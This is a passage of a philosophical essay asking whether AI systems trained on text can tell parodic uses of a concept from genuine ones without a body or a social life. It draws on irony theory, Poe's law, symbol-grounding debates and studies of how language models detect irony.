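# Whether AI needs a body and a social life to tell genuine uses of a concept from parodic ones

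## What a parodic use of a concept is, and what the argument claims

People use concepts in earnest, but also to mock, pretend and spoof. Readers and listeners tell these uses apart many times a day, mostly without noticing. According to one argument, an AI system trained on written text cannot do this, or can only imitate it, because it has no body and takes no part in social life.

A project misses its deadline, and the manager goes before the directors and takes the blame for the whole team. Afterwards, one team member says to another, "That is what I call leadership." This is a genuine use of the concept because the speaker is committed to its fitting the case. If the colleague answers, "No, that was a stunt," the speaker has to answer the objection.

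Suppose the manager had instead told the directors that an intern lost the files. The same colleague says the same words, but does not think that blaming an intern is leadership, and expects the hearer to see this and catch the scorn. Irony is saying something one does not endorse, intending the hearer to notice this and pick up a different attitude.

A week later the staff newsletter prints a spoof award citation, signed by an invented chairman. It commends the manager for "valour under questioning", notes that the intern's name came out within four minutes, and ends with "That is what I call leadership". The citation is a parody, an exaggerated imitation of a recognisable style or kind of speaker. Its use of "leadership" is parodic because the writer applies the concept to mock people who would apply it in earnest, without sharing their commitment. The citation is also satire, because it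 ridicules a real person. Parody and satire often occur together, but either can occur alone. A mock-heroic sonnet about a cheese sandwich parodies a verse form but ridicules nobody, while a columnist writing in her own voice can satirise the manager without imitating anyone.

Rossen-Knill and Henry (1997), in *The Pragmatics of Verbal Parody*, break parody into four acts: the parodist intentionally re-presents the object, flaunts the re-presentation, criticises, and is comic. The award citation includes all four, and the flaunting matters most here, because readers who didn't recognise the copy as a copy would take it for a real award citation. Rossen-Knill and Henry start from the view that parody is a highly situated and intentional human behaviour. That view is about what making a parody requires. Recognising one may not require the same things, and most of the dispute about machines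 is over recognition.

Pretence is a broader category than any of these. It includes acting, children playing shop, and lying. A liar hides the pretence, whereas an ironist wants it to be recognised. For example, a deputy who despises the manager but hopes for a promotion might tell the chief executive, "That is what I call leadership", and want to be believed. A colleague who says the same thing because they have heard the wrong story, and think the manager took the blame, is using the concept genuinely, even though it does not fit.

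Logicians also distinguish using a word, which is talking about what it stands for, from mentioning it, which is talking about the word itself. "Leadership is rare" uses the word, and "'Leadership' has ten letters" mentions it. Quotation marks usually show the difference in print, but in conversation people switch between the two without warning. One of the two main theories of irony developed from that observation.

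### Echo and pretence

The oldest account of irony, which goes back to the Roman rhetorician Quintilian and holds that the ironist means the opposite of the words, has two problems. First, if both colleagues watched the manager blame the intern, the ironic remark would just be a roundabout way of saying "that was not leadership", which they both already know. Second, some ironic remarks have no opposite. In *Ironic speakers, vigilant hearers*, Mazzarella and Pouscoulous (2023) imagine two people leaving a restaurant after a bad lunch, and one asks if the other remembered to pick up a business card. A question cannot be false, and this one is ironic because it is absurdly irrelevant.

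Sperber and Wilson (1981), in *Irony and the Use-Mention Distinction*, proposed that an ironic speaker echoes a thought. The speaker mentions the thought, attributes it to somebody else (or to an earlier self), and conveys a dissociative attitude towards it, anything from amused tolerance to contempt. The thought may come from a particular person, such as the friend who recommended the restaurant, or it may be a common hope or norm. In the intern case, it might come from the company's leadership posters or from the manager's self-image. The hearer therefore has to notice that the thought is not the speaker's own, work out who might plausibly hold it, and identify the speaker's attitude towards it.

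Three years later, Clark and Gerrig (1984) responded with a different account in *On the pretense theory of irony*. They argue that the ironist pretends to be someone with poor judgement addressing an uninitiated audience, and intends the real addressee to discover the pretence. The ironist mocks the imagined speaker, the imagined listeners who would agree, and the utterance itself. On their account, the hearer must imagine a fool who would say "That is what I call leadership" about such a manager, and recognise that the colleague is pretending to be that fool.

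Many remarks fit either account. Veale (2025), in *Me, Myself and Irony*, gives the example of someone who looks at an expensive sports car on a street of litter and broken windows and says "what a great place to park!" The speaker could be stating the opposite of what everyone thinks, playing an imprudent person, or quoting the owner's inner dialogue. The spoof citation fits pretence better because its speaker is an invented chairman, and the remark between colleagues fits echo better. The choice between the theories matters less for the question about machines than what they share. Both treat the speaker's attitude as central and hold that the speaker leaves it implicit, so the hearer must infer it. "It is ridiculous to call that leadership" expresses the same scorn but is not irony, because the speaker states the attitude outright.

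### What the hearer has to work out

Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the capacity to explain and predict what people do by attributing beliefs, intentions and desires to them. "She thinks the manager behaved badly" is a first-order attribution, and "she thinks I know the manager behaved badly" is second-order because it attributes a belief about a belief. Researchers usually tie irony to second-order attribution, and comparing the ironic colleague with the lying deputy shows why. Neither believes their own words, but they differ in what they take the listener to know and what they want the listener to believe.

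Recognizing irony can depend on common ground, meaning what speaker and hearer both know and know that they share. Guo, Sun and Guan (2026), in *Decision Biases and Intent-Irony Decoupling in Large Language Models*, wrote test stories that isolate it. In each version, Amy and Cathy sing equally badly in an opera and Amy says, "Tonight we gave a superb performance," but the listener changes. When Amy says it to Cathy, who was there, the remark passes as irony. When she says it to Bob, who spent the evening in a bar and doesn't know how the show went, he can't see through it. When she says it to a strict director who may dismiss singers for their mistakes, it is a lie.

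But the link between irony and second-order belief is looser than it looks. Mazzarella and Pouscoulous point out that a speaker can be ironic to someone who holds the opinion being mocked. The colleague could roll their eyes and say "That is what I call leadership" to the manager's one admirer, who would get the point without agreeing. They add that metaphors, too, are often obviously false if taken literally ("the restaurant was a trap"), yet understanding metaphor does not track performance on second-order belief tasks the way understanding irony does. They propose that the hearer needs "second-order epistemic vigilance", a sense of how well other people check what they hear. To take the colleague as ironic, the hearer must believe that the colleague has considered the thought that this was leadership and found it silly.

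They also conclude that a mismatch between words and facts is neither necessary nor sufficient for irony. Tone or expression can convey irony to a hearer who knows nothing of the facts, so a mismatch isn't necessary. Nor is it sufficient, since lies and honest mistakes also contain one, and a sincere difference of values can look like one to the hearer. Suppose a colleague who admires ruthlessness sincerely says of the manager who blamed the intern, "That is what I call leadership." The hearer is startled, but the use is still genuine. A machine that flagged all praise attached to a bad event would catch a lot of irony but misclassify this colleague, along with the deputy. Such a rule is a shortcut that uses a surface feature to get the right label in a dataset without the understanding that the test was meant to measure.

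### Poe's law

Poe's law, an internet adage about parodies of extreme views, also concerns people like the earnest admirer of ruthlessness. In a 2005 forum thread about creationism, Nathan Poe wrote that it is "utterly impossible to parody a Creationist" without someone mistaking the parody for the real thing, unless it includes a winking smiley or some other blatant sign of humour. In *Poe's Law, group polarization, and argumentative failure in religious and political discourse*, Aikin (2012) distinguishes three versions of the law.

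The weakest version is only that some people will keep mistaking parodies of religious extremism for sincerity. Aikin's example is the Landover Baptist website, a parody of American fundamentalism whose published letters come mostly from readers who scold its owners for getting Christianity wrong. Aikin thinks this version is close to a truism about indirect speech. The letters are also poor evidence of how hard the parody is to recognize, since the owners probably post only angry letters from people who missed the joke. The site also gives readers a clue by linking to a shop that sells atheist T-shirts.

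A stronger version is that for every parodic page there is a sincere page at least as extreme. This would imply a third version, that a reader cannot tell from the content of a page without overt cues whether it is parodic. Readers can recognise a parody by its overt cues or by its exaggeration, and exaggeration does not distinguish parody if sincere writers are just as extreme. Aikin clarifies these versions without arguing that any of them is true, and the strongest is surely false of many parodies. But to the extent that it holds, a reader with a body and a rich social life has no more to go on than a machine given the same words without overt cues. Information from outside the passage, such as the T-shirt shop, does help. A machine's errors on bare snippets of text therefore mean little until one knows how people do on the same snippets.

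### The argument

The systems in question are mostly language models, which are large networks of adjustable numbers that compute how likely each possible word or piece of a word is to come next in a text. Developers start with random numbers and run an enormous collection of writing through the network. At each position, a program compares the prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the numbers slightly to make that word more likely. This training favours networks that distinguish sincere from sarcastic uses, even if nobody labels the sarcastic sentences, because the distinction improves prediction. For example, the replies that follow "That is what I call leadership" differ according to whether people in the thread are praising or jeering. Developers then train the model further on sample conversations, people's ratings of its answers, and automatic checks, such as whether code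 runs. Training is text-only if it uses written language alone, but many current systems also learn from images and sound.

Against such systems one can put the following argument.

1. Telling a parodic use of a concept from a genuine one needs a grasp of what the speaker is doing and of what the concept is normally for.
2. That grasp comes only from bodily experience or from participation in social practice.
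3. Systems trained on text have neither.
4. So they can at best match surface patterns that tend to accompany parody.

This argument is a reconstruction from several literatures and has no single canonical text. The theories of irony above supply most of step 1. A hearer who did not know that people praise leaders for taking responsibility would see nothing odd in praising one who dodged it. A hearer who knew this but could not infer the speaker's intentions could not tell whether the speaker was joking or lying.

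The argument depends mainly on step 2, which has two versions joined by an "or". In the bodily version, words must be connected to the things they are about, and only a creature that senses and acts can ground them in this way. In the social version, concepts belong to practices in which people hold one another to account for what they say, and mockery depends on the earnest practice, much as the philosopher J. L. Austin thought that joking and acting were parasitic on serious speech. A solitary robot with cameras and hands would meet the bodily requirement but not the social one. A chatbot has no body, but people rate its answers and complain about its mistakes. Whether that amounts to holding it to account is debatable, so step 3 is less secure for the social version than for the bodily one.

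*Irony Machines*, an essay on literary theory and AI, comes close to steps 1 and 4 through a different argument. Earlier sarcasm detectors were trained on posts that their writers had tagged as sarcastic, and looked for patterns of wording that signaled sarcasm. The essay grants that this worked remarkably well for crude sarcasm and that newer models are much subtler. But it objects that a statistical analysis of what people explicitly say, however large, cannot recover what they leave unsaid.

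That inference is too quick, because other people often say elsewhere what a writer leaves unsaid, when they reply to the joke, explain it to someone who missed it, or argue over whether it was one. A human reader of a spoof citation also starts from the words on the page. *Irony Machines* itself discusses the critic Wayne Booth, who conceded that no hard evidence in *Tom Jones* could prove Henry Fielding ironic, since Fielding might have been pretending to be ironic, and so on without end. Paul de Man concluded that nobody can stop this regress. If Booth and de Man are right, every reader faces the gap between what is said and what is left unsaid, and a defender of the argument still has to show what a body or a social life adds that lets people cross it.

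Step 4 also assumes that a judge either grasps what the speaker is doing or matches surface patterns, with nothing in between. Veale reports a result that fits neither description well. Veale asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to write 1,000 ironic comparisons, such as "Lady Gaga is the Jane Austen of understatement", and another 1,000 without asking for irony. When Veale then asked the model, in fresh conversations, what someone who made each comparison would feel towards its subject, it answered admiration for 69 per cent of the ironic set. Its direct ratings of each line's irony separated the two sets only a little better than guessing, with a score of 0.58 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

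So far this looks like step 4 in action. But Veale also had the model rate each line from 0 to 100 for how positive and how believable it was, and combined the two ratings:

insincerity = positivity × (100 − believability) / 100

The Lady Gaga line, rated 50 for positivity and 10 for believability, gets 45. This measure separated the sets with a score of 0.81. The model could make both estimates that the judgement needs, but it did not combine them when asked for the judgement itself. It is a small model, much less capable than those of 2026, and some lines in its "ironic" set were plain compliments, which lowers every score. Still, the phrase "surface patterns" poorly describes an estimate of whether anyone could believe a piece of praise.

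### Three readings of "requirement"

The word "only" in step 2 makes a body or a social life a requirement. This requirement could mean at least three things, which call for different evidence.

The argument could be a claim about learning. Bodily or social experience might be the only way to acquire the ability to spot a parodic use, even if it isn't needed afterwards, just as most people learn to swim with someone holding them up and later swim alone. This is an empirical claim, and fairly open to refutation. Evidence can come from people who lack some kind of experience and acquire the ability anyway, from text-only models on tests with the shortcuts removed, and from comparisons of models trained with and without images and sound. One clear success, without shortcuts, by a system that never had the experience would refute the claim that it is the only way. Failures are weaker evidence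 for the claim, because a model may fail from a lack of data or size.

Having a body or a social life could also be part of the skill itself, as moving one's feet is part of waltzing. Test scores are less direct evidence for or against this reading, because two very different processes can give the same answers. Better evidence would show whether people draw on bodily or social responses while they judge, whether their judgement gets worse when something interferes with those responses, and what a model computes as it reaches its answer. Researchers can study the model's computation with probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a property, such as whether the speaker means it, from the model's internal activity. If the skill is only sorting uses correctly, a bodiless system that did so in every kind of case would refute this reading. To defend it, someone would have to argue that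 the skill includes more, such as finding the citation funny or having to answer to the manager for calling it a joke.

On the remaining reading, the requirement concerns only what counts as understanding. A system might sort every use correctly and still not understand parody, just as a perfect forgery of a banknote passes at every till but is not money, because it came from the wrong place. No test result could show otherwise, so the claim has to be judged by argument about the concept of understanding, including whether those who make the claim apply it evenly. Few would say that a historian fails to understand a joke in a Roman inscription because the historian never lived among Romans, though a defender can answer that the historian has at least lived among people. A moderator deciding whether to take down the spoof citation can leave this reading aside, since the moderator needs only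 the right answer from a system.

The meaning of step 4 therefore depends on which claim is being made. If the claim is about learning, step 4 is a prediction that text-trained systems will go wrong when the cues don't match the truth, as with the lying deputy and the earnest admirer of ruthlessness. It makes no prediction if the claim is about what counts as understanding. Someone who expects these systems to fail on such cases, and responds to their success by saying that they still don't really understand, has switched from the first claim to the second and needs a separate argument for it.

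## Arguments that words need a connection to bodily experience

The bodily version of step 2 starts with the question of what connects a word such as "leadership" to the thing it refers to, whether the word is used earnestly or not. If only a creature that senses and acts can make that connection, a system trained on text uses the word without connecting it to leadership. It would then be unsurprising if the system failed to recognize when someone was mocking leadership.

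### The room, the dictionary and the octopus

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person looks up the shapes of the characters, copies out the shapes the rulebook prescribes and passes them back. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are corresponding with a native speaker, yet the person in the room does not understand any of the Chinese. A computer running a program also just follows rules about shapes, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

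The Chinese room is a poor basis for predictions about parody, because Searle stipulates that the room's answers are perfect. If someone asked in Chinese whether an award citation was a spoof, the room would answer correctly. Searle's claim is about what counts as understanding. His argument also doesn't support the idea that adding a body would produce understanding. When critics proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and arms, Searle replied that the camera would only feed more symbols into the room.

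In a 1990 paper, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem and proposed a bodily solution. The problem is how symbols inside a system could have meaning of their own, without a person to interpret them. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells his main example, in which a learner who knows no language gets a Chinese dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Looking up a word leads only to more words, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. Harnad's solution was to tie symbols to two kinds of sensory representation: copies of the shapes that objects project onto the sense organs, and records of the features that stay constant across a category and so separate, say, horses from other animals.

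Harnad was criticising older AI programs, which manipulated symbols by explicit rules, and he expected neural networks to help. Language models are neural networks, but those trained only on text have only vectors, which are lists of numbers that stand for pieces of text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that relating vectors only to other vectors raises the same problem.

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller proposed a thought experiment about language models. Two English-speaking castaways live on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics, and after listening long enough it can predict how either castaway would reply to the other. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering the castaways itself.

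The octopus can use the word "coconut" much as the castaways do because it has learned which words tend to come before and after it. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) retell the example and explain that this skill would not help the octopus pick out which object was a coconut. Bender and Koller also argued that the octopus would fail when a castaway asked about building a coconut catapult, since it has no experience of coconuts or catapults. It also cannot test its guesses about what the castaways intend, which matters because Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and the speaker's communicative intent.

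Unlike the Chinese room, the octopus thought experiment includes a prediction that the imitation will eventually break down. That prediction has failed for questions about catapults. Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in 2023 that models often gave plausible answers to such questions, and models have improved greatly since. One likely reason is that the octopus had only two people's messages to learn from, whereas a language model's training text includes engineering manuals and sailors' memoirs. The coconut example supports Bender and Koller better, because a system without sensors cannot pick out an object in front of it, however much text it has learned from. But a moderator does not need to recognize a leader by sight to decide whether an award citation is a spoof.

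### Concepts as re-enacted perception

In 1999, the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou proposed a mechanism for the bodily view. He argued that thinking about something partly re-enacts perceiving it and acting on it, so the concept of football draws on the sight of a pitch, the movement of kicking and the sound of the ball. Psychologists call this embodied simulation. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) uses the verb "grasp" to illustrate the idea. In its example, someone who understands the verb links it with "hand" and "object" and also recalls what it is like to close their fingers around something and adjust the pressure.

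The weak claim about simulation is that people often run such simulations when they understand words, which makes their understanding richer or quicker. The strong claim is that the simulation is the concept, so someone who could not run it would not have the concept. According to Step 2, the necessary grasp comes "only" from bodily or social experience, so the bodily half of that step depends on something close to the strong claim. Brain scans showing activity in movement areas when people read "grasp" would support the weak claim but would not settle the strong one, because the activity might result from having already understood the word. The concepts of people born blind are a better test of the strong claim.

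"Leadership" is a difficult case for the strong claim because it has no particular look or feel. A defender can say that people build the concept from bodily ones, such as walking in front or standing firm. On an intermediate view, which Floridi and colleagues draw from Guy Dove's work, language lets people think about things far removed from perception, but only because they already have a bodily foundation. This view fits abstract concepts better, and it still rules out understanding in a system without that foundation.

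### Five things called grounding

People mean different things when they say that language models lack grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five connections that people call grounding.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example for "leadership" |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A word or internal state and the thing itself | The word picks out what leaders do |
| Sensorimotor | A word and stored perceptions or movements | A remembered sight of someone stepping forward |
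| Relational | A word and other words | "Team", "responsibility", "blame" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' understandings of a word | Colleagues check that they mean the same by it |
| Epistemic | A word and a store of facts | An encyclopedia entry on leadership |

They argue that only referential grounding, which connects a word to the thing it refers to, solves Harnad's problem. Harnad's own solution, sensorimotor grounding, connects a word to an image or movement stored in the same system, but doesn't explain what makes the image an image of anything. To separate the two kinds of grounding, they imagine an implant called a sensorigraph that records everything its wearers perceive and do from birth. Millions of people wear one, and a neural network learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network's words would have rich links to sights, sounds and movements. Yet, like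 a language model, it would have learned from records of other people's contact with the world and had no contact of its own. They grant that the recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does, but they regard that as a difference of degree.

Most philosophical theories of what makes an internal state refer to something combine two ingredients. The first is a flow of information, as when smoke indicates fire. That is not enough, because smoke cannot misrepresent fire. The second is a history of selection or learning that gives the state a function, which it can then fail to perform. For example, evolution selected certain neurons in the visual system for detecting edges, so it is an error when one fires and there is no edge.

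Coelho Mollo and Millière find both ingredients of reference in some text-only models. These models get information about the world through the people who wrote the text. Later training, in which human raters reward truthful answers, gives the models the function of getting things right about the world, which they can fail to do. More senses or a body would not automatically give a model this function. CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match pictures with captions, has some sensorimotor grounding, but its training gave it no standard of truth. SayCan, a robot project, uses a language model to break an instruction such as "bring me an apple" into steps, but the model does not learn from whether the robot succeeds. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

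The weak point in this argument is that raters reward answers that look true to them, so one could equally say that the training gives a model the job of satisfying raters. Automatic checks, such as running code, are less open to this objection, but they cover only some subjects.

### Reference by inheritance

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) point out in reply that most people have had no contact with much of what they talk about. In their example, ants crawling over sand happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, reads the same words in a one-sentence article and texts them to a friend. He knows nothing else about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved the result, so Luke's word must refer to Peano.

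Luke's beliefs cannot explain this, since his one substantial belief about Peano describes Gödel. He is connected to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back, speaker by speaker, to Peano. Similarly, someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech still says something false when they point at an elm and call it a beech. This is externalism, the view that things outside a speaker's head determine what their words refer to. The text that goes into a language model has the same kind of history. The model's words may therefore refer even if it has no access to that history, provided it counts as a member of the community.

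Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Izzy, who has lived from birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen connected to his brain. He learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would say that Izzy's words refer to the world outside. This counts against the idea that reference needs perception, though Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have settled the question. But Izzy has a body and wants to get out of the chamber, so the example does not show whether his words would still refer if he had no needs at all.

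Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reply that a name passed from one speaker to another keeps its reference only if the new speaker intends to use it as the previous one did. Saul Kripke, a founder of externalism, observed that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor. Intentions also settle what ambiguous words mean. Whether "A bat is stuck in the window" is about an animal or a piece of sports equipment depends on what the speaker had in mind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models have no such intentions, not even unconscious ones, so their outputs have only "ersatz" meaning. Readers supply this meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the words.

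They argue partly from how models process text, saying that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether it means the animal or the equipment. This is true only where the text enters the network. Later layers adjust each vector according to the surrounding words, so a "bat" in a cave and a "bat" in a cricket match soon have different vectors. In another argument, which does not depend on this claim, they imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but wildly different meanings, and whose writing has the same statistics as ours. A model trained on that writing would end up identical to one trained on English, so they conclude that the model is not sensitive to meaning. An externalist can accept that the models would be identical but reject the conclusion, because externalism already allows two speakers with identical heads to refer to different things. It is also hard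 to see how people could mean wildly different things and still write the same books.

More importantly for parody, the argument is about what a model's outputs mean, not whether they are correct, and a moderator needs only correct outputs.

### Meaning as a place in a network

Piantadosi and Hill question the assumption that meaning depends on reference. People understand "justice" and "wit" even though there is no object to point to, and they understand "perpetual motion machine" even though no such machine can exist. A postage stamp is also hard to define by its looks, since a country could have stamps made of glass, or stamps larger than a house for very large packages. Something is a stamp roughly because people pay for it and attach it to a letter so that somebody will deliver the letter. On this view, known as conceptual role theory, a concept gets its meaning largely from its relations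 to other concepts, as "stamp" does from its relations to payment, letter and delivery.

Text carries much information about those relations because people with the concepts wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill compare inferring the relations from text to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. In their account, the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut because it doesn't know what one looks like, but people likewise had the concept of water before they knew its chemical composition. They treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, and accept that perception and action like ours might give a machine the richest and most human-like understanding.

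Conceptual role theory suits "leadership" well. To see that the manager failed at it, a reader mostly needs to know a set of relations: leaders answer for their teams, blame passes up the hierarchy, and an intern has little power. The standard objection is that the same pattern of relations can fit many things. Conceptual role theorists often use the rules for "and" as an example, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern, since current flows only when both switches are on. Something besides the pattern must make it about statements rather than switches.

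Defenders of a structural match between text and world reply that the pattern in text is too rich to fit just anything. Researchers gave GPT-3, a text-only OpenAI model from 2020, a few colour words with the numbers computers use to display those colours. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, the model then gave good estimates of the numbers for other colour words. Ramidi and Scharp (2026) collect many such results in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*. They hypothesise that the vectors separate systems learn from text, pictures, sound and brain recordings share an underlying geometry. In one experiment they describe, by Aho and colleagues, a program had to match two new words to two new pictures by comparing each with concepts it already knew. It succeeded about 80 per cent of the time with 21 known concepts and about 90 per cent with 83, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.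 In another, by Schnaus and colleagues, a program that had never seen a picture paired with a word sorted pictures into ten named classes. It was right 51.1 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

Ramidi and Scharp use the hypothesis to argue that the octopus could connect words to objects if it had an underwater camera. It could build vectors from pictures, search for the transformation that best aligns them with its word vectors, and eventually produce an image of a coconut. Because the camera is a sensor, this does not show that text alone is enough to identify an object, but it does show how little else might be needed. Ramidi and Scharp also discuss the possibility that some of the similarity between the two sets of vectors comes from the methods used to make them, and that some reflects human life on Earth. A match alone does not amount to reference, as Coelho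 Mollo and Millière insist, because some mapping exists between almost any two structures.

The usual explanation of the match is that words occur together when the things they describe occur together. People who write about hiking mention mountains, trails and camping. Parody and irony make that pattern less reliable. The award citation, for example, puts "valour" next to a manager who blamed an intern. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises a proof by Merrill and colleagues that relies on a related assumption, that each expression means the same wherever it occurs. If so, a learner can reproduce a language's meanings from the assertions in text alone. But real text mixes assertions with unlabelled jokes. A system that recovers the structure of the world from this mixture either benefits from most writing being earnest or has learned to give the jokes less weight.

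### Whether borrowed grounding counts

Both sides now agree that models get something from the grounded people who wrote their training text, but they disagree over what to call it. Floridi and colleagues say that models circumvent the grounding problem rather than solve it. They represent the human and machine routes to a belief as chains of arrows in a diagram. A person can consult and interpret written content, and also has a direct arrow to the world, which stands for experience. The model's route runs from a prompt through the trained network to an output, which a human then interprets. This route has no arrow to the world. In their view, cameras and robot sensors do not add one, because they only supply more representations.

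The diagram shows this position precisely but gives no argument for it. Light reaches a person's brain as nerve signals, which are also representations, so there must be a further reason to count eyes as contact with the world and cameras as mere content. The paper's reason is the richness of human experience and its place in a social practice. This moves the argument away from reference and towards experience and accountability.

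They also say that a model works in a "quoted environment", where it learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France", not that Paris is the capital of France. This matters for irony because, on the echo theory, a hearer has to recognise that the speaker is in effect quoting somebody. One could argue that a system that takes in every sentence as a quotation cannot notice when the speaker is also quoting, though people's written replies can still reveal it.

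Floridi and colleagues judge a model by its answers, and count an answer as sound if a well-informed person could have drawn every statement in it from reliable content. A model that took the spoof citation for a real award, and reported that the company had honoured its manager, would fail this test in the same way as one that invented a refund policy. They expect such failures to be inevitable somewhere, but their framework does not imply that these failures will be more common with parody.

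In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) use "grounding" to mean tying symbols to a reality outside the symbols, and "embodiment" to mean physical presence in space. They define intelligence as having motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causes and the ability to learn from experience. They argue that prediction needs no grounding, and that the other three need an environment that responds consistently to what the agent does, but that this environment can be digital. Their example is a software agent that earns money online by selling code and small programs, tracks which work pays best, and asks a cooperative human to handle bank transfers.

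Their conclusion depends on a definition of intelligence that leaves out feeling, and they accept that an uncaring algorithm could be intelligent. That definition is reasonable for selling code, but it is less clear whether intelligence without feeling is enough to see what is funny about the award citation.

Specialists were divided even before these papers. About half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

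### From reference to mockery

These arguments are almost entirely about what words refer to, or a closely related kind of meaning. Parody also depends on what philosophers call "force", which is what a speaker is doing with a sentence, such as asserting, asking or promising. The term can be extended to mocking. When the ironic colleague and the sincere admirer of ruthlessness say "That is what I call leadership", the word "leadership" refers to the same thing both times. Otherwise the ironic remark could not mock anyone's idea of leadership. The two remarks differ in force, so even a complete and correct theory of reference would not explain how a hearer tells them apart.

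A person can refer to something without being able to recognise a parody of it, and can recognise a parody without understanding its subject. Luke can refer to Peano, but he would probably mistake a parody of Peano's logical notation for real mathematics. The people who wrote to the parody site Landover Baptist to correct its theology had bodies, and their words for God and sin were as well connected to experience as anyone's. Someone who knows nothing about cricket can recognise a spoof match report from the date, 1 April, and a bowler called Sir Loin of Beef, even if they could not say which technical terms the writer had exaggerated.

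*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) offers a way to describe what Luke lacks. It treats reference as a profile that includes descriptions, memories, inferences, feelings, social uses and ways of accepting correction, and it argues that language models inherit a derivative version of such profiles from text. A name can refer with hardly any profile behind it, but understanding a joke about the person or thing it names usually takes more, and which parts of the profile are needed varies from joke to joke.

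A very tight connection between words and things would rule out parody. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) discusses China Miéville's novel *Embassytown*, which features an alien language that can only refer directly to real states of the world. Its speakers have fully grounded words but cannot produce metaphor or fiction, so they could not have written the award citation.

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, give a mathematical account of what a listener can recover from words, and it applies to force as well as to reference. Let M be the meaning that a speaker intends, U the utterance and C the context. Then

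H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The left side is how uncertain the meaning is to someone who has only the words. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains when the context is known, and the second is the uncertainty the context removes. Suppose that "That is what I call leadership" is equally likely to come from the ironic colleague, the lying deputy or the sincere admirer. The uncertainty given the words alone is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If knowing who is speaking to whom settles the meaning, the first term is zero and the context removes all 1.58 bits. A judge who has only the words will be right at most one time in three.

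Cheng and Cotterell prove that limits of this kind hold for any representation of the utterance, however much text the system has learned from. These limits come from the information available to the judge, so they don't support the bodily argument. As with Poe's law, a person who had only the same six words would do no better. Cheng and Cotterell's definition of context includes the earlier conversation. If a written thread shows that the manager blamed an intern and that the speaker despises the manager, a text-only system has that part of the context too. It would lack the speaker's tone of voice or raised eyebrow, but a microphone or camera could supply these without a body.

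To get from grounding to parody, then, the argument needs an extra premise:

*Nobody can tell whether a use of a concept is parodic without a grasp of that concept that only bodily experience provides.*

This is not true in every case, since the reader who knows no cricket is a counterexample. It is more plausible for parodies without a helpful frame, where the reader has to notice the exaggeration. Parodists choose which features to exaggerate. In the spoof citation, the intern's name comes out within four minutes, and the detail is funny because readers feel how quickly that is to give somebody up. Saying that the manager wore a blue tie would not be funny. To see the difference, a reader has to know what matters about leadership and courage, and people may learn this by having something to lose. They know fear as a racing heart and a wish to be elsewhere, and they know that "valour" describes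 people who stay anyway.

Ma and Narayanan provide some of the theory behind this, although they end up rejecting it. A system that only predicts symbols, they say, does not rank situations as better or worse, and values have to come from outside the symbols. In living things, values come from the body's need to keep itself alive, and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio has argued that human reason depends on this kind of bodily regulation. If that is right, and if noticing exaggeration requires a sense of what matters, a system with no needs should have trouble noticing it.

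Ma and Narayanan answer that survival is just one difficult goal among others, and that human ratings can also teach a system to distinguish better from worse. Coelho Mollo and Millière offer a second answer, pointing out that patterns in language carry information about which features of the world people find salient. For example, people write far more about bosses who blame their juniors than about the colour of the bosses' ties. A system can learn from this which details matter to people without caring about any of them, much as an anthropologist can learn what is shameful in a village without feeling ashamed. The comparison is imperfect, because the anthropologist has felt shame in their own life. Still, the small model that Veale tested had never needed anyone's approval, yet it could estimate how positive and how believable a piece of praise was.

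This leaves the bodily argument with a claim about learning that is more modest than step 2. Bodily experience may help most where a parody depends on something that people feel but seldom write down, such as the point at which a fitness instructor's encouragement becomes unbearable. If so, text-trained systems should do worse on parodies of exercise classes, massages or long-haul flights than on parodies of award citations and annual reports, even when the two sets are equally hard for people and equally well represented in the training text. The strong claim about simulation instead predicts that these systems will fail wherever the frame gives no help.

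## Arguments that concepts need participation in social life

The social version of step 2 is mainly about force rather than reference. People commend a manager or promise a refund in front of others, who can rely on what was said, object to it or complain later. According to the social version, someone who has never taken part in such exchanges cannot grasp what a speaker does by commending, and so cannot notice when a speaker only pretends to commend. This claim is separate from the bodily one, even though everyone who has taken part in social life so far has had a body.

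### Pretending has to be learned

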